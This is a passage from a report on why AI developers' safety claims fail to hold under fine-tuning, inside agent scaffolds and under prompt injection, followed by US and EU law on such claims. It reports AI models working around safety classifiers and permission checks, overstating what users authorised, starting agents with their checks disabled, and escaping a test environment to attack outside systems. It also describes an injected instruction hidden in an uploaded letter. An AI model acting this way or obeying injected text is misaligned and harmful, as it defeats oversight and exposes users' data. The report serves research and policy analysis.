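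Even successful filtering limits only what the model remembers. O'Brien's filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a relevant text. A claim that a model lacks dangerous knowledge may therefore no longer hold once somebody connects the model to a library of scientific papers. A model that knows little biology may be worse at finding and judging such papers, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Filtering is also hard to apply to hacking, because defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

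### Training models to resist tampering

Other methods train a finished model so that later tampering either fails or ruins the model. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) counts such a defence as successful if the attacker cannot get a model that both answers harmful requests and is still capable. The attacker has the weights and can choose the data, method and length of training.

Existing defences mostly fail this test. Their developers often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same kinds of defence, the best lasted only several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models and found none that reliably resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. One defence, TAR, slightly reduced the harm from attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.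 But a version released by TAR's developers scored about 18% on knowledge before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

The defences did better against a weaker attack, limited to 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. After this attack, Qwen3-8B defended with Booster scored 0.56 for harmfulness at Booster's default settings, and 0.07 once Hossain and colleagues had adjusted those settings to counter the attack. They adjusted two defences in this way, and after full-strength training the score was at least 0.82 with either. A fine-tuning service could hold its customers to limits like those of the weaker attack, so defences that fail for open weights may still be useful there.

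*Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports a method for models that are only partly open. The developer protects a small set of safety-critical weights, for example by freezing or encrypting them, and leaves the rest open to training. The method's threat model excludes attackers who delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part, on the grounds that this takes far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. A safety claim based on this method could hold for a hospital that follows the normal training procedure. Whether it holds against a determined attacker depends on how many more resources the excluded attacks take.

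Counting training steps can also make an attack seem more expensive than it is. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A developer could truthfully say that its model withstands 5,000 steps of harmful training even though an attacker could get past that protection in an afternoon.

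## Claims inside agent scaffolds

A company can also change how a model behaves without altering its weights, by running it inside an agent scaffold. A simple chatbot may call the model once for each message, while an agent may call it dozens of times for one task. Developers base many of their claims about behaviour on tests of single prompts and replies, so those claims may not hold inside an agent.

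### What a scaffold does to a request

Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's agent to send a patient's test results to his new doctor. The scaffold, which is the software around the model, adds context such as the hospital's instructions, a list of tools, notes from earlier sessions and the patient's record. It may rewrite the request as a plan and split the plan into separate calls to the model, one to look up the results, one to find the doctor's address and one to send the file. It feeds each result back to the model until the task is done. It also turns the model's text into actions, so when the model writes a line in an agreed format that names the email tool and its settings, the scaffold sends the email.

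Each step can weaken a claim about the model's behaviour or increase what the model can do.

| Step | How it can weaken a behaviour claim | How it can raise the capability ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Adds context** | Long or hostile material can compete with the safety instructions | Documents supply knowledge the model lacks |
| **Rewrites** | A neutral task description can lose the words that would have led to a refusal | A clear plan keeps the model on course |
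| **Splits** | Each call may contain only a harmless-looking piece | The model can solve parts of a problem that is too hard to solve at once |
| **Repeats** | The model gets more chances to comply, and early errors feed later ones | The model can check its work and try again |
| **Turns text into actions** | A model that refuses in words may still call the tool | The model can run code, search databases or operate equipment |

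In the hospital example, the call that sends the file may contain only an address and an attachment. The model then cannot determine whether the patient agreed, even if the nurse's original message made that clear.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, use the term "scaffold-generalisation" for the assumption that a model's test answers predict its behaviour inside a scaffold. The tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. For example, a test might tell the model in a few sentences that its company will replace it tomorrow, and ask whether it would secretly copy itself. In a real office, the same news might arrive in one email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files. Nobody would ask the model whether it would copy itself, and it could do far more than answer yes or no.

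An agent differs from a model answering a questionnaire in its inputs, its possible outputs, the length of the interaction and the way the scaffold structures its reasoning. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that anyone who relies on scaffold-generalisation therefore needs substantial evidence for it. They cite experiments in which scaffolds improved models' performance so much that testing the models without them would have badly underestimated what they could do. One simple scaffold raised a model's success rate on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. Another raised the share of an OpenAI model's machine-learning solutions that beat the median human from 13.6% to 59.1%.

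They also cite two studies of model behaviour. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out inside an agent scaffold, even without a jailbreak. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, after standard safety training, a misaligned model behaved well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this evidence preliminary, and one of their arguments is weak. They reason that companies would have little reason to build scaffolds if a model's answers already predicted its behavior inside them. But a scaffold could make a model much better at writing code without affecting its refusals. They also acknowledge that extra reasoning can make models safer, since models trained to think through written safety rules before answering became harder to jailbreak.

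This objection applies less directly to developers that already test models as agents, as Anthropic does in Claude Code. But a developer can test only some scaffolds, and customers can put the model into many others that the developer neither builds nor controls.

### Six models in three general scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much common scaffolds change safety scores. Gringras put the same questions to six models, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinions to please them) and whether the model refused the right requests. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and treated a scaffold as equivalent to direct use if the difference in scores was reliably within two percentage points.

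In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the critic scaffold, a second call to the same model criticises the first answer, which the model may then revise once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model breaks a question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

The table gives the share of safe answers with direct use, followed by the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

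| Model | Direct use | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| **Mistral Large 2** | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| **Llama 4 Maverick** | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
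| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | Excluded |
| **All models** | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

On average, ReAct and the critic made almost no difference, while map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. Map-reduce barely changed the average sycophancy score, but it made Opus 4.6 much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so. With direct use, Opus resisted the user's opinion in 49% of cases and Llama in 11%, but under map-reduce their rates were within three percentage points of each other.

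Much of the damage from map-reduce seems to come from lost information. Most of the tests were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 runs and found the options in 75 of the inputs to the splitting step. The options reached the first worker call in none of the runs, the second in three and the third in five. When Gringras gave every worker the options, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

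Part of the 7.3-point drop may not occur in a product whose users ask open-ended questions, because those questions have no answer options to lose. The same splitting could still remove important details, such as a patient's age. In a small pilot with another kind of scaffold, most of the smaller calls kept the answer options, but none received the original system instructions. A builder who writes safety instructions for such an agent can't assume they reach every call.

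The form of the question also affected the scores without any splitting. In a separate experiment, Gringras asked five models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Sycophancy scores were 19.6 points better overall in open-ended form, with a gain of 32.9 points for Opus and 2.9 for GPT-5.2, which changed which model ranked first. A language model graded the open-ended answers and a fixed rule graded the multiple-choice answers, so some of the difference may come from the grading.

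The critic had a side effect that its average does not show. Some passages in the bias test contain enough information to answer the question, while others don't, so the correct answer is "unknown". The critic raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% when the correct answer was "unknown", but cut it from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained enough information. In a follow-up that kept the number of calls fixed, instructions to look hard for bias lowered accuracy on the bias test in all six models, by between 2.3 and 22 points. Chains of the same length with minimal instructions changed it by less than four points. Similarly, if a hospital adds a strict reviewer to its agent, the agent could withhold answers that are plainly in the patient's notes.

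Two scaffolds with the same name can also behave differently. On 50 bias questions, Gringras's map-reduce lowered DeepSeek's accuracy by 28 points. A version built with LangChain, a popular toolkit for agents, let its workers see the original question and lowered accuracy by only four points. The description "tested with map-reduce" is therefore too vague to support a claim about another company's product.

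These scaffolds were simpler than most commercial agents. The ReAct version had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, and it used a tool in only about a quarter of the runs with the relevant records, so its result is weak evidence about an agent that can read the web or send email. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Leaving Opus out reduced the average map-reduce loss to 5.6 points.

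### Five scaffolds for scientific work

The effects were much larger when researchers combined specialised scaffolds with harmful requests. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) sent four OpenAI models 50 requests for ways to make a chemical compound more dangerous. They tested the models both alone and inside five scaffolds built for chemistry or biomedical research.

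In the direct condition, each request was sent three times as written and counted as a success if any answer was harmful. In the adaptive condition, an automated attacker revised its request after reading the model's replies.

| Model | Direct requests: change inside the five scaffolds | Adaptive attack: success against the model alone | Adaptive attack: success inside the five scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
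| **GPT-5.2** | 0 to +70 points | 56% | 36% to 76% |
| **GPT-5.5** | 0 to +46 points | 2% | 38% to 60% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | −2 to +18 points | 10% | 28% to 66% |
| **GPT-6 Luna** | −2 to 0 points | 2% | 8% to 30% |

In half of the 20 model-scaffold pairs, the model complied with no more direct requests than it did alone. The DrugAgent scaffold raised GPT-5.2's compliance rate from 2% to 72% without any jailbreak, but had no effect on GPT-6 Luna's. The STELLA scaffold did not raise any model's rate.

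The adaptive attack succeeded more often inside the scaffold in 19 of the 20 pairs. The exception was GPT-5.2 inside CACTUS, where the success rate fell by 20 points. STELLA made no difference to GPT-5.5 on direct requests, but it raised the adaptive attack's success rate by 52 points. A builder who tested only direct requests would have concluded that STELLA preserved the model's refusals.

GPT-5.2's success rate on direct harmful requests rose from 2% alone to 20% inside ChemToolAgent and 24% inside Biomni. The model could have refused less often, or the scaffolds could have made it better at chemistry. On 50 difficult science questions, it scored 62% alone, 68% inside ChemToolAgent and 70% inside Biomni, and those gains seem too small to explain the rise on harmful requests. Lee and colleagues did not isolate which part of a scaffold was responsible, so the cause could be its instructions,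 added context, repeated calls or tools.

GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, and Lee and colleagues call for experts to check whether the chemistry was correct. The percentages therefore measure apparent help more reliably than real danger. Each of the 50 requests counts for two percentage points, and the researchers ran the adaptive attack only once because of its cost. Small differences between scaffolds could easily be chance, but the rise for GPT-5.5 from one successful attack to between 19 and 30 is too large to be explained that way.

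### Why the two studies give different answers

Gringras found that two scaffolds changed the average score by less than a point, while Lee and colleagues found that attack success rose by more than 50 points. The studies measured different things, so both results can be correct.

Gringras's overall score depends very little on harmful requests. The study mostly tested bias, sycophancy and truthfulness, and only 125 of its 2,617 questions were requests that a model should refuse. If a scaffold had cut the refusal rate for those requests by 40 percentage points and changed nothing else, the overall score would have fallen by about 1.9 points, which is within Gringras's margin for calling two setups equivalent. The study's closest equivalent to the chemistry results points in the same direction. Under map-reduce, Llama 4's refusal rate for unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%, so the share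 it did not refuse tripled.

The average increases are also smaller than the worst cases. Across all 20 pairs, the chemistry scaffolds raised the success of direct requests by an average of 9.5 points, or 3.5 excluding DrugAgent. Under the adaptive attack, the average increase was about 29 points. Gringras's study included no attacker, so it provides no evidence about someone who adjusts a request after each refusal.

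The scaffolds differed too. Gringras used plain, general-purpose designs and kept the tests' own instructions in most of the calls. Lee and colleagues used systems that other researchers had built to be good at science. This difference may matter a great deal, but we can't tell how much from these two studies, because the researchers tested only one model in common, GPT-5.2, and asked it different questions.

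Gringras's results could support a developer's claim that a simple critic leaves a model's average score on these tests about the same, but not a claim that the model still refuses dangerous chemistry requests inside a laboratory's agent.

### Refusals that do not carry over to tool calls

Even a very simple scaffold can make a model's actions differ from what it says. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models tools but no planning software or memory. They wrote matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was an ordinary chat message, and another asked for the same thing with tools available.

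The researchers used fixed rules to identify unsafe tool calls. A call broke the rules if, for example, it asked for protected patient data or filled in an approval field with text saying that approval had been skipped. They then calculated how often a refusal in chat failed to carry over:

*D* = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (all requests refused in chat)

Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat. With tools available, it made an unsafe call for about 150 of those, so *D* was 52%. Because *D* includes only requests that a model refused in chat, a model does not get a worse score just for refusing less often there.

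The researchers also varied the system instructions. The last three columns break *D* down by the kind of instructions the model received.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | *D*, overall | *D*, neutral instructions | *D*, safety reminders | *D*, encouragement to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
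| **Llama-3.1-70B** | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| **Gemma-3-27B** | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
| **Command R 7B** | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely to fail to carry over. A buyer who compared the models on chat refusals would have missed this difference. Safety reminders lowered *D* in every model, but never to zero, and by only two points in Mistral. Encouragement to use tools roughly doubled *D* in Mistral and Command R. Many builders include such encouragement because an agent that hesitates to use its tools is of little use.

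Command R's low score may partly reflect a general tendency not to use tools. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. A builder who got Command R to use tools more often might also get more unsafe calls.

Gupta and colleagues looked for an explanation inside the models and found that a pattern of activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. The pattern might therefore help a monitor predict unsafe calls, but restoring it is a crude way to prevent them.

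The requests with tools mentioned the tools explicitly, so the wording changed along with the setting. The rules also flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs. None of the models was close to the strongest available in 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2. The results still show that a refusal rate measured in chat is not enough to support a claim about actions.

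Newer models can also get around the limits that a scaffold sets. Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic says that these cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions and that the model was trying to finish the user's task. An agent may need 100 completions for one task, so if the cases were spread evenly, they would affect fewer than one task in 100. A company that relies on permission checks should therefore enforce them in software that the agent cannot change.

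### Prompt injection

A scaffold also exposes the model to text that neither the builder nor the user wrote, which makes prompt injection possible. A letter uploaded to a hospital's system might contain invisible instructions for the agent to send the patient's records to another address. The attack works if the model treats these as its real instructions.

The user may be innocent, so refusing harmful requests from users is not enough to stop this. The scaffold determines which outside material the model reads and what a successful attacker can make it do. If the hospital's agent can send records only to addresses that staff have approved, the hidden instruction does much less harm, even if the model follows it.

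Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 shows how much attack success rates depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat, one attack failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

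The safeguards therefore prevented only about a quarter of the eventual successes. The attempts were also far from independent, since just ten independent attempts, each with a 17.8% chance of success, would succeed at least once 86% of the time. The coding and graphical results come from the same weights, but a buyer who saw only the coding result would think the problem was solved, and one who saw only the graphical result would think the model was unusable as an agent.

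Later models did much better. The Decoder reported that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3%. In a more general test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6% and 2.8%. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

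Anthropic's most favourable claim depends on its own scaffold. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic saying the injection success rate for Opus 5 "drops to ~0" with several layers of defence. The layers are the model's training, probes that look for injections and Auto Mode, a feature of Claude Code. A company that runs Opus 5 in its own scaffold still gets the training, but it doesn't get Auto Mode and would have to find out whether the probes run on its traffic. The near-zero figure is a safeguard claim about Claude Code, so the company would have to measure its own rate.

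In its September card, Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an external test of indirect prompt injection. It reports results for coding, computer use and browser use separately, so builders can look up the setting closest to their own product. But a good score does not rule out related failures. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. An attacker might try to exploit this with a document stating that a manager has already approved a transfer.

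OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average of 0.21% successful attacks per query can't be compared directly with the 2.0% for Opus 5, which allows 15 attempts. At 0.21% each, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The companies also used different attacks and settings, so the figures do not show which model is safer. To compare them, a builder would have to run the same attacks on both models in its own scaffold, with the same number of attempts and the safeguards it plans to use.

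### What developers publish about finished agents

Few companies had published evidence of this kind about their agents by the end of 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, examined 30 widely used agents: 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. It was presented in June 2026 but covers information only up to 31 December 2025.

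The 2025 AI Agent Index found agent-specific system cards for only four of its 30 agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Few of the other evaluations tested the whole agent instead of the model inside it. For 25 of the agents, the developer had disclosed no internal safety test results, and for 23 the index found no information about third-party testing.

The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as its guardrails, its isolation from other systems and any known incidents. They found no information for 135 of the 240 fields.

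| Type of agent | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|
| **Business platforms** | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| **Browser agents** | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| **Chat products** | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Staufer and colleagues searched public sources and did not test the agents. An empty field means they found no public information, so the company may have done the work without publishing it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields.

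Browser agents had little documentation and a great deal of freedom. Once a user had started it, Perplexity's Comet carried out tasks without asking for approval, whereas ChatGPT Agent asked before sensitive steps such as paying. In 2025, security researchers found that Comet could treat malicious text on a web page as a command, and that attackers could extract data from connected services. Staufer and colleagues found research by Perplexity on reducing prompt injection, but no safety evaluation of Comet itself and no third-party testing.

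The business platforms often left safety to their customers. Seven of the 13 platforms described guardrails that customers could set up, but no way to isolate the agent from other systems. HubSpot's agents required approval for actions by default, but customers could set them to run in the background without it. A test of the default settings would not cover an agent that a customer had set to run without approval.

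Most of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a buyer could often consult a system card for the underlying model. But nine of the 30 let the customer choose between models from different companies. A customer who switched models would need a different system card. They would also need a new test of the whole agent, because the same scaffold affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Luna so differently.

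## What the law requires of safety statements

Laws affect safety claims in two main ways. A government can penalise a company for a misleading statement. It can also require a developer to give builders the information they need, and specify which company is responsible for the finished product. The United States relies mostly on penalties, and the European Union relies more on requiring developers to share information. The main US lawsuits against AI developers date from June 2026 or later, and their claims are allegations, not findings.

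### California's SB 53

The most specific US rule on these claims is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", those that train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including their own later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. A hospital that fine-tunes Claude, or a firm that builds a chatbot on it, is probably not a frontier developer, because it uses far less computing power.

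| Rule | Smaller frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| **No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it** | Yes | Yes |
| **No materially false or misleading statements about following its own safety framework** | No | Yes |
| **Publish each new model's intended uses and any general conditions on use** | Yes | Yes |
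| **Publish a framework, follow it and summarise risk assessments** | No | Yes |
| **Civil penalty** | None specified | Up to $1 million per violation |

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Developers may put the required information in a system card, so a document that companies used to write voluntarily can now fulfil a legal duty.

The ban on misleading statements is narrow because it applies to statements about "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A false claim that a chatbot handles self-harm conversations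 well would fall outside the ban.

The law takes account of other companies' products. It defines deployment to include making a model available for "combination with other software", and it excludes harm from such a combination only if the model did not materially contribute. Harm is therefore not excluded just because it happened inside someone else's scaffold. But the law does not require developers to state which safeguards were on in each test.

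A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A sincere belief based on careless testing could fail the second condition. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The exception covers only statements, so a large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty even if it sincerely thought it was complying.

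The first public allegation under California's SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring safeguards against misalignment at that level. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which its tests suggested it could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for this ability.

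If OpenAI's reading is right, it followed the framework and could truthfully say so. Under the Midas Project's reading, the good-faith exception might excuse OpenAI's statement that it had complied, but not the missing safeguards. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

SB 53 did not cover the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's categories of reportable incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model's deception of its developer can also trigger a report, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI had opposed the law before asking for a stronger version, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen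 SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The law's ban on misleading statements does not depend on a reportable incident, so it could still apply to what OpenAI said about containing its models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it, her office said the state's Attorney General would be able to sue large developers for false statements or missing reports, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has enacted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the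 laws share an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and government bodies check what they disclose.

### The federal test for deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a much older and broader rule, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bars deceptive commercial practices whatever the product. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

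The agency considers how the intended audience would understand a claim. A hospital's software buyers may know that a refusal rate depends on the filters, while a parent choosing a homework app probably doesn't. Accurate details elsewhere may not correct a misleading claim because, according to the 1983 statement, reasonable people may read only a headline. A developer could therefore mislead customers by leaving a bad result out of a launch announcement, even if it reports that result deep in a system card.

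The FTC also requires companies to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they make it. If an advertisement refers to tests, the company must already have them. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting evidence and what experts consider adequate. A company can break this rule with a claim that later turns out to be true. The rule therefore covers much the same claims as the definition of an overclaim.

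The FTC's 2025 case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, shows how the rule applies to an untested configuration. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but the FTC alleged that its model was built to classify academic writing and was right only 53% of the time on general text. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without reliable evidence. Even if the tool had been 98% accurate on academic essays, that would not have supported a claim about other kinds of text.

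CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported that the FTC opened an investigation into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on 30 September. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each demand was more than 50 pages long and sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. An FTC spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was gathering information about potential consumer protection violations.

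Asking for incident records and marketing together makes sense under the deception test, because investigators can compare what a company knew with what it told customers at the time. The demands are not evidence that either company misled anyone. Even if the FTC finds deception, it usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can order the company to change its practices and seek fines if the company breaks the order.

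### The lawsuits against OpenAI

After the July attack, state attorneys general warned OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 4 August 2026). Florida had already sued over ChatGPT, and other plaintiffs followed in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Plaintiffs | Main legal basis | Central allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
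| **1 June** | Florida | Deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, misrepresentation and public nuisance | OpenAI falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe |
| **14 October** | Eight states | Consumer protection | OpenAI misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety |
| **12 November** | Four nonprofits, against OpenAI and four other developers | California's Unfair Competition Law | The developers' models escaped control and attacked outside systems |
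| **16 November** | California | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | OpenAI misled the public about its controls during testing |

Florida's case against OpenAI concerns the company's conduct as well as its statements, so a court could reject the deception claims and still find OpenAI negligent. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of safety and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the suit contains ten counts and seeks up to $10,000 per violation.

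The eight states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. To prove deception, the states also have to connect the alleged harms to something OpenAI said or left out. But ChatGPT is OpenAI's own app, so OpenAI can't argue that a builder removed the safeguards. OpenAI also admitted in August 2025 that those safeguards can weaken in long conversations, so an unqualified assurance may be harder to defend if OpenAI made it after learning of that limit.

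California's case is about models that OpenAI had not released. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state acknowledges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its public models. It alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves them out of models it is training or experimenting with, while assuring the public that its experiments are under strict control and constant oversight. If so, OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards could be misleading about its research even if they are accurate for ChatGPT.

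The two sides also disagree about openness. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. That disclosure could mislead the public if OpenAI presented the 27 as a full list, but it would be less misleading if OpenAI had selected the serious cases and explained how it chose them. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since July.

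One of OpenAI's statements about the attack shows why a claim should specify whose data it covers. Xinhua reports that OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if OpenAI meant its own customers. A Hugging Face customer who read only OpenAI's statement could easily have misunderstood it.

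The title page of California's complaint against OpenAI cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, so the state does not have to show that OpenAI's statements concerned a catastrophic risk. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and 400 violations would total $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total penalty could therefore depend more on how the court counts violations than on the amount set for each one.

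The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits used the same law to sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They could not have sought penalties under SB 53 because only the Attorney General can seek them. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state is also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

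### What EU law requires developers to tell builders

The EU's AI Act requires a developer that supplies a general-purpose model (the model's "provider") to give documentation to the companies that build on it, even if the developer makes no public safety claim. Under Article 53, the documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, how it interacts with outside software and what builders need to integrate it.

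Annex XII does not list safety test results or the filters used during tests. A builder could still argue that a large drop in performance without those filters is a limitation the developer has to explain. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. Companies that download weights can therefore have the weakest legal right to information about safeguards, even when they have the most to replace.

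The Act's rules on modification determine who takes over which duties.

| What the builder does | Its position under EU law |
|---|---|
| **Builds a chatbot on a model through an API** | Provider of the chatbot, but not of the model |
| **Fine-tunes the model with a third or less of the original training computing power** | Usually still not a provider of the model |
| **Fine-tunes it with more than a third** | Provider of the modified model, with model duties limited to the change |
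| **Rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk** | Provider of that high-risk system |

In the last case, the original provider normally has to cooperate and hand over necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with component suppliers about the information and technical access the providers need. High-risk uses include some in hiring, education and medical devices, so the provider of an AI tutor that grades students has more duties than the provider of one that only explains fractions.

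The one-third rule comes from European Commission guidelines published in July 2025, and it is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. When a builder trains all the weights, the computing power needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the builder's data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the builder would have to use more than 5 trillion to become a provider of the model. In Guo and colleagues' worst case, training on 100 harmless examples removed most of a model's refusals. At 500 tokens each, those examples would contain 50,000 tokens, a hundred-millionth of that threshold.

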